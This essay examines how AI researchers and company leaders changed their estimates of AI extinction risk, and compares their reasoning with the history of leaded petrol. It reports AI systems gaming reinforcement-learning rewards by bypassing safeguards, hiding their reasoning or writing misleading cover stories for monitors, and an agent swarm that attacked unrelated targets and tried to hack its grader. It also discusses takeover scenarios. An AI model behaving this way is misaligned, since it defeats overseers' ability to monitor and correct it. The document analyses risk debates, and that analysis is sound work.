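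On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He had worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

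In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

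Coxon stopped working on AI, began to speak in public and took a position on who should decide. He also rejected the excuse that had consoled Hinton, that somebody else would have done the work anyway, so his sense of responsibility may have changed too. It is harder to say whether he had become more worried, because his resignation posts show what he believed when he left, but not what he believed when he started at OpenAI. The reasons he gave were competition and the speed of progress in hacking and research. Fortune describes the summer's incidents alongside his resignation but does not quote him citing them as a reason.

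Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc's paraphrase, that the company is not on a path to finding a plan, is a little stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

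Hubinger had held this kind of belief for years. In 2019 he was the lead author of a paper arguing that training could produce a system whose goals differed from the ones its developers had rewarded. His "more than 10%" is also a minimum that could mean 11% or 60%, so we can't tell from it whether his estimate had risen. He does seem to have become more worried about pace. Later in September he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

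Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon's announcement. He explained why on 11 September in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), where he writes that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". The resignation changed when he spoke and how much he said, but he had already decided to leave.

Benton expects that people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive "within the next couple of years", and thinks such systems could permanently disempower humanity. He points to the summer's incidents, and says it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided one as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also thinks competition makes every company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

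Although he thinks humanity may not survive, his policy is mild. He writes that simply holding progress at its present pace could be a win, and he is optimistic that engineers could build tools to enforce such a limit. The obstacles he sees are antitrust law, under which companies could be sued for agreeing to restrain themselves together, and a lack of political will. He doubts that political will can develop while the public cannot see what the companies are doing, so he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks from AI systems, to show that outsiders can check them.

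Coxon, Hubinger and Benton described much the same danger, but Coxon left the industry, Benton went to inspect it from outside, and Hubinger stayed. Their beliefs about the risk were too similar to explain their different choices, which depended more on what each thought one person could achieve from a given position. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

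Their agreement should not count as three separate findings, because Hubinger was Benton's manager, all three worked at the same company, and they had seen the same incidents. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction*, reports that some computer security experts who also saw those incidents thought the right response was tighter oversight rather than panic.

### Paul Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano has published numerical estimates of the danger for years, so readers can compare his views at two dates. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.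 He now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board.

In April 2023, Christiano told a podcast that there might be a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reached human level (Fortune, 2023). That month he also published separate estimates for different kinds of disaster, because people kept confusing them. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the main ones. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He added 9% for other ways AI could lead to most people's deaths, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

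22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

The total is his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned that these were rough guesses and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

The table in *Paul Christiano* lists these alongside two later interviews, one on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 and one described in Patel (2026).

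| Date | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | At any time, allowing for efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| October 2023 | Very powerful AI exists | By 2030 | 15% |
| October 2023 | Very powerful AI exists | By 2040 | 40% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | Within a year, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
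| November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year, at full speed and without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |

Christiano's 22% estimate of takeover risk covers all future years, while his later estimate of about 10% covers only one, so the lower figure does not show that he became less worried. A fairer comparison uses his 2023 estimate of a 15% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Spread evenly over those seven years, that is about 2.3% a year. If takeover had a 22% chance once such AI existed, the risk for a typical year was about half a percent.

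2023: 0.023 × 0.22 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5% a year

2026: 0.10, or 10% in the coming year

By this rough calculation, his estimate of the risk in a single year rose about twentyfold. Nearly all of the rise comes from timing. If a takeover would require superintelligence, a 10% chance of takeover and a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence imply about a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists.

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30

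That is not much more than the 22% he gave in 2023, and the difference is smaller than the day-to-day variation he reported in his answers.

The two 2026 figures assume slightly different conditions. The 1 in 3 assumes that developers do not slow down, whereas the 10% seems to allow for some precautions. At full speed the risk of takeover would be higher, and so would the result of the division. But a higher figure for a reckless race would not show that Christiano had changed his mind, because in 2023 he also put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He finds Christiano's picture, "except for the timing, remarkably close" to the one Christiano might have given in 2016.

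The change was already visible in September 2026, when *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he had more evidence to cite: hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR about Anthropic.

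The METR finding was presumably from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published eleven days before the interview and examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence the way mathematicians can check the proofs. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

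Christiano also changed the policy he recommended. In 2023 he urged companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which commit a developer to add safeguards or stop if its models become dangerous enough. In November 2026 he said developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", until they could protect the algorithms from theft. He thought this would take months, perhaps as long as a year.

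His argument is about keeping the option to slow down later. Suppose a company builds something close to superintelligence, sees signs that it is losing control, and halts. If a thief has already taken the model or the methods behind it, a less careful group can carry on, so the halt protects nobody. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. He admitted that few people shared his view, and said he was speaking as a private citizen rather than for OpenAI's board.

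### Employees who have seen the unreleased models

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

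Mills describes two technical problems behind these fears. One comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by bypassing a safeguard when cheating gives a higher score.

The other problem makes such cheating harder to catch. Developers have relied on models to write out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another program can check it for signs of rule-breaking. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. A clean monitoring record is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model that hides its reasoning would have one too.

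The people who described these problems worked with the models or knew the internal debates, so they had evidence that outsiders lacked. But Mills did not conduct a survey, her sources were anonymous, and she does not say what share of the staff "many" represents. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Her report is therefore good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but poor evidence of how common they are. Someone could also easily believe that a company cannot release a model safely, but not that AI will kill everyone.

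OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company, in the replies Mills quotes, disputes that its employees hold these views. Anthropic's point about internal models is a strong objection to a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on unreleased models.

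### Sam Altman on danger and regulation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was alarmed about AI before he helped to found the company in December 2015. That February, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The next month he called on governments to regulate it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still favoured regulation in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. That month he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

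In the autumn of 2026 he supported restraint again. He responded favourably when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). In November he called a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains Pachocki's scheme, in which companies would adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but thought the measure had drawbacks as a basis for limits.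 Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a limit based on loss alone would miss dangers that arise in that later stage, the one that worried Mills's sources.

Altman changed his policy position at least twice, but these statements give little sign that he changed his mind about the risk. He described AI as a threat to human survival in both 2015 and 2023. In 2025 he objected that approval rules would make the United States lose its lead, which would be a reason to oppose them even if the danger was as great as ever.

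Pachocki's proposal, which Altman supports, also differs from the licensing system Altman wanted in 2023. Under licensing, the government could refuse permission, whereas each company would adopt Pachocki's limits itself and could presumably abandon them. Altman's circumstances had changed too. In 2015 he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and strict rules for AI developers would have affected him little. By 2025 he ran one of the companies that would have needed approval. It is impossible to tell from his public statements whether the argument about American leadership persuaded him or he found it useful.

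### Dario Amodei and the case for going slower

Dario Amodei worked on AI risk for years before he ran a company. He co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Christiano and others, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 at 25%.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a turbulent and inevitable rite of passage. But he also warns against "doomerism", and complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

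Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called for AI developers to slow down. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He also feared that this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

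The other reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He argues that the damage was small because the agents had limited abilities, and that a more capable swarm with the same aims could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet by building a lasting network of hijacked computers.

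Amodei also explains why he did not want to slow down in 2023, when Bengio and others called for a pause. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

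This argument could justify a change of policy even if Amodei's estimate of the danger had stayed the same. It is also convenient for him, since it implies that he was right both to oppose a pause in 2023 and to want a slower pace in 2026. Its weakness is that the time could have been used for more than alignment research. Governments could have written laws, companies could have improved their security, and outside inspectors could have learned how to work inside them. Amodei was asking for inspectors and new laws in 2026, and preparing either doesn't require a powerful model to practise on.

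In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei insists that his basic strategy "remains the same". He still thinks an outright pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes careful developers can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people choose to do. On this view, his earlier percentage estimates of the chance of disaster make sense only as predictions of how well people would choose.

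Amodei's essays therefore show that he now thinks serious harm could come sooner, and that his policy changed with that belief. They do not show that he thinks a catastrophe is more likely in the end. The most important belief behind his strategy is that careful work can make AI safe, but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

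Amodei backed the new policy with several measures. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the company with access like an employee's. In November he added a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could become longer. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

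In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach the critical level. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be less than three months.

6 × 14 days = 84 days

The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using older models while they waited. The waiting period might still be useful if it gives people time to find faults in a model before it helps design its successor. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

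A two-week wait seems a weak response from someone who fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, but it makes more sense given his belief that a company that stops alone lets others get ahead. Coxon said the same belief kept researchers working.

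## Why do other technologists stay unworried, or become less worried?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has seen the same language models and heard about the same incidents, but he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The "zero concerns" in the headline were about the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", LeCun said. He blamed the companies for testing them in sandboxes (supposedly sealed computer environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed".

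He held the same opinion three years earlier, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table on the first try, and a house cat can plan complex actions. He thinks AI systems need a *world model*, a way of predicting the results of their actions. He said in a lecture at Brown University that language models manipulate words so well that "they fool us into thinking they are smart" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

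He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (金融界, 2026), he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said robots still can't do many chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (iNews24, 2026) adds that he thinks AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He expects progress to be gradual, so he rules out a superhuman AI suddenly appearing and taking over.

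The gap in physical skill is real, but AI agents can do a lot through software alone, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. Another of his objections is out of date. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him saying that language models use the same amount of computation on every response and cannot think for long about a hard problem, but many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

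LeCun expects human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, probably from new designs, according to the same Digital Watch summary. According to a slide copied in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". In 2023, Bengio estimated 5 to 20 years. So the two disagree less about when such machines will arrive than about whether people will be able to control them.

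### Safety by design

LeCun wants to build AI that plans by using a world model to predict the result of several possible courses of action. The system would give each result a penalty score and carry out the plan with the lowest one. Part of the score measures how badly the plan does the job. The rest comes from guardrails, which are fixed penalties for things the system must avoid.

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

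Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a knife across a room. The short route has a task penalty of 1 and the long route a task penalty of 3. If a child is standing on the short route, a guardrail adds 100 to that route's penalty, so the robot compares 101 with 3 and takes the long route.

LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning gives a language model a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but a cleverly worded prompt may get round it. A planner has to score every plan before acting on it, using penalties that engineers can set in advance. LeCun compares the task to making aircraft safe, which succeeded after decades of careful engineering and regulation. Bengio's renewed optimism also rests on a design, but LeCun's system, unlike Bengio's Scientist AI, would have goals.

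The guardrails are hard to write. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone first solves a hard problem in the part that sets the system's basic penalties. Penalising the system for hitting a child is fairly easy, but penalising it for misleading people or gaining too much power is much harder. The better the system is at finding plans that incur few penalties, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that nobody thought to penalise. This is the problem of incomplete goals that Russell described. The comparison with aircraft is weak here because an aircraft does not search for gaps in its own safety rules.

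LeCun has a simpler answer to people who fear a bad design. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," he said in 2023, as TechSpot reported. His answer works if the builders discover the danger in time and are willing to stop.

### LeCun's move from Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta after a reorganisation in 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* says that Meta had pulled his research group into short-term projects and that there was talk of restricting what the group could publish. His opinion of the danger did not change when he left Meta, so it cannot have depended entirely on his job there.

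But the move is a weak test of whether his interests influence his opinion, because he took his research programme with him. In a talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he already called it AMI, for "advanced machine intelligence", and promised systems that were safe by design. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as a bet that large language models are a dead end. A founder has at least as much reason to believe that as a Meta executive did. A job in which his opinion worked against his interests would be a better test.

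LeCun attributes his opponents' views to their motives. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and called Amodei "deluded". He may be right about some of them, but their motives don't affect whether anyone can write adequate guardrails.

### Leaded petrol

The people who put lead in petrol were also confident that they would notice if it was unsafe. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous, and early in 1923 Midgley himself had to stop work to recover from exposure to it. But when the US surgeon general asked about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that nobody had done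 the experiments.

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died after making the additive. Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that brief contact was harmless. General Motors had meanwhile turned to Robert Kehoe, a young doctor in Cincinnati, who concluded that better ventilation and handling would protect the workers. He was largely right, but it was harder to determine how decades of breathing exhaust fumes would affect everyone else.

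At a government conference in May 1925, Kehoe argued that nobody should abandon such a valuable product because of opinions. He said the companies would give it up if someone could show that it caused harm. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. A committee then examined 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, and found no good reason for a ban. It warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for more studies, most of which the government left to the industry.

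Kehoe therefore did much of the research himself. He ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, funded by the companies that made and sold the additive, and was medical director of one of them, the Ethyl Corporation. For about forty years his laboratory had a near-monopoly on data about lead in American bodies. Critics had to show harm before anyone would act, and Kehoe had most of the evidence they would have needed.

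Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. Because lead was so common, he assumed that it was natural in the body. He also concluded that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that lead was harmless below a certain level in the blood. But the villagers were a poor comparison group because they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air and his equipment kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory, which let him measure amounts of lead that other laboratories could not distinguish from their own contamination. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. His team then measured lead in layers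 of Greenland ice and found that it had increased more than two-hundredfold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

Patterson's measurements of ice and seawater, which the industry did not control, gave researchers the comparison with an unpolluted world that they had lacked. His results showed exposure, but evidence of illness came from others, notably Herbert Needleman, who reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. As American refiners cut the lead in petrol, average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

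Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, though he thought it was naive about medicine. The next year he still defended leaded petrol before a Senate committee. His rule had helped keep leaded petrol on sale, and it had also helped him keep believing in it. A slow, widespread harm produces few obvious victims at first, so their absence in 1926 should hardly have reassured anyone.

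Staying unworried is not in itself a sign of error. People remember leaded petrol because the insiders were wrong, but Watson also opposed rules for a danger nobody could measure, and he turned out to be right that recombinant DNA was safe enough.

### Researchers who became less worried

Some AI researchers say they are optimistic because of how training works and how models have behaved. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the machine learning researcher Nora Belrose argues that training is "almost impossible to trick". Developers can read every weight in a network and use backpropagation to improve its score on whatever they choose to measure, whereas parents and animal trainers cannot see or adjust the connections in a brain. A network that was secretly planning to kill people would use part of its computation on a plan that doesn't improve its score. Training favours simple solutions,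 so in Belrose's view it will tend to remove the plan.

The argument has a gap, because two networks can give the same answer to every training example even if one is honest and the other behaves well only because it expects correction if it doesn't. Both get the same score, so training can't favour the honest one on score alone. The argument then depends on honesty being simpler, which is plausible but difficult to establish for very capable systems. In a signed comment, Belrose replies that a network has "internalised" a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations, and that researchers can study when this happens.

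Her collaborator Quintin Pope criticises a popular argument for pessimism, which holds that evolution shaped people to have children, yet they ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream, so training may also produce AI systems with goals nobody intended. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises his reply, which is that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had none, whereas developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay disputing that AI would suddenly become much more capable and abandon human values.

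Belrose wrote that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from a "fast takeoff", in which people would have little time to correct mistakes, but she thought gradual progress was more likely. The acceleration Amodei described in 2026 is therefore directly relevant to her argument, although fast progress can still be continuous. She gave no earlier estimate of the danger, so her essay is better evidence of optimism in 2023 than of a change of mind.

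In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, which was circulating by November 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that he is fairly convinced, "more and more so over time", that models already try to do what their developers intend. He discusses an experiment in which a model acting as a share trader made an illegal trade while its colleagues pressed it for results. He thinks the model had guessed what its bosses wanted. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

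He also considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, and nobody has found any there. That answer is less convincing after 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face deceived researchers, and Mills's sources described internal models that sometimes hide their reasoning. Neither report shows a model planning to take over the world, but the absence of a plan in a model's written reasoning is now weaker evidence that it has none.

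A pseudonymous forum user, genericmodel, questions whether good behaviour should have reassured anyone. People who worried about AI had expected training with human feedback to work, or seem to work, for a long time before it failed. If both sides predicted good behaviour, seeing it is little evidence for either. But Garriga-Alonso had expected much more cheating from reinforcement learning than he saw, so it was reasonable for him to become less worried.

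Models can also become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models follow their developers' intentions more closely, but not closely enough to offset the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but each lapse does fifty times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as great.

### David Dalrymple's two changes of mind

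David Dalrymple has changed his mind in both directions. Until recently he directed a British government programme to contain AI systems that nobody could trust. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he recalls reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil when he was eight and assuming for years afterwards that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He gave up that belief because of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned without any human games and beat the version trained on them. Dalrymple concluded that an AI could become extremely capable without picking up anything human.

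Language models changed his mind again. He had been questioning each new one to see whether it was becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think that some were. He also cites research in which developers trained a model to write insecure code and the model began praising Hitler. This suggests that models represent good and evil in general, so teaching one vice encourages others. He expects that teaching one virtue will likewise encourage others. He thinks that learning mostly from human writing gives models a slight inclination towards good, which careful training can strengthen.

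He now puts the chance of doom below 5%. According to the episode's introduction, which an AI model wrote, his estimate was between 70% and 80% in 2022. But the summary also says he considers the gradual disempowerment of humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad, so his current estimate doesn't work for anyone who counts that as a catastrophe.

Evidence from 2026 both raised and lowered his worry. He thought Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction, and that the later Fable 5 was an improvement. Like Mills's sources, he blames reinforcement learning for rewarding deception, but he thinks companies will limit it because customers don't want misaligned products. He admits that the published evidence is "not as significant as my non empirical vibes", which makes his conclusion hard for others to check.

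Dalrymple also expects AI systems to restrain one another. Suppose 20 agents work together, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against people on a given day. He says a majority would never do so. That is right if their failures are independent, because the chance that at least 11 of the 20 fail on the same day is tiny.

independent failures: 167,960 × 0.001¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁸ a day

But if the agents share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 31% over a year.

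shared failure: 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31 a year

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this problem. Dalrymple answered that giving the agents different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and using different models would help further. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that failures may be far from independent.

### Where the disagreement lies

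Teller and Oppenheimer understood the same calculations and disagreed about what governments would do. LeCun and Hinton disagree more about the technology itself, especially about whether people can keep a more intelligent system within limits they set. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, says that people's views on AI risk depend heavily on how much they expect AI to speed up science, and that experts' views of AI's impact differ a thousandfold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects less of AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 but thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many other real risks.

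People who agree on the probability may still want different amounts of proof. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and call it "a tail risk worth considering". Bengio says even 1% would be unacceptable. Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, as Kehoe put it on his critics, but she also argues that a pause could be dangerous because chips would keep improving while research stopped. If chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years, and ending the pause could cause the sudden jump she fears.

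Self-interest explains some of these people's views better than others. Kehoe's income and reputation depended on leaded petrol, and LeCun's company depends on his being right about world models. Dalrymple, however, had built his career on containing untrustworthy AI, so his new optimism undercut his earlier work. Garriga-Alonso points out that safety researchers have an incentive too, since a bigger problem makes their jobs more secure. People in AI can gain money and prestige from both alarm and reassurance, whereas the companies that sold leaded petrol funded most of the research on it for decades.

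## How far does new evidence explain the changes?

Technologists who change their minds usually credit the evidence. Hinton points to PaLM's jokes, Bengio to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Dalrymple, who became less worried, to language models that seemed to him to be growing wise. This explanation is flattering, since it makes changing one's mind a sign of honesty. One way to test it is to ask whether the evidence surprised them, because people who already expected it should not change their estimates much when they see it.

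### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

Bayes's rule makes this test more exact. It implies that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Suppose an engineer is waiting for the result of a safety test and thinks two outcomes are equally likely. One would raise the engineer's estimate of the danger to 30%, and the other would lower it to 2%. The engineer's estimate should already be 16%.

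0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

An engineer who says 5% while waiting for the result is mistaken. That figure would be right only if a bad result had about an 11% chance or were much less alarming than the engineer supposes.

People can still predict which way their confidence will move. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that the newspaper will make them more confident. The 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances the 99% chance that it will rise by one point.

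Steep rises should be rare, however. Someone who puts a danger at 1% should expect at most a 1 in 10 chance of later putting it at 10%, because that possibility alone brings the average of their possible future estimates up to 1%. By the same reasoning, no estimate should have more than an even chance of doubling.

### ChatGPT and the arguments people already knew

Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* soon after GPT-4 came out. He had noticed that each impressive new model made many people more worried, including people who had expected models to improve. To show what might be going wrong, he imagined someone waiting for GPT-6. This person thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their current estimate of the risk should therefore be 42%.

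0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone might think that GPT-6 will probably be frighteningly smart. While GPT-6 is still an abstraction, they put the risk from such a model at only 20%, and their overall estimate comes out at 18%. When the model arrives and is as smart as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50% because they hadn't predicted how they would react to it.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI did exist.

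0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.08

When he pictured facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing the report. He had followed the research showing that models improve predictably with size and had no particular reason to expect progress to stall, yet part of him was surprised when he first used the new models. Bengio similarly said that he had accepted Russell's argument in 2019 without digesting it.

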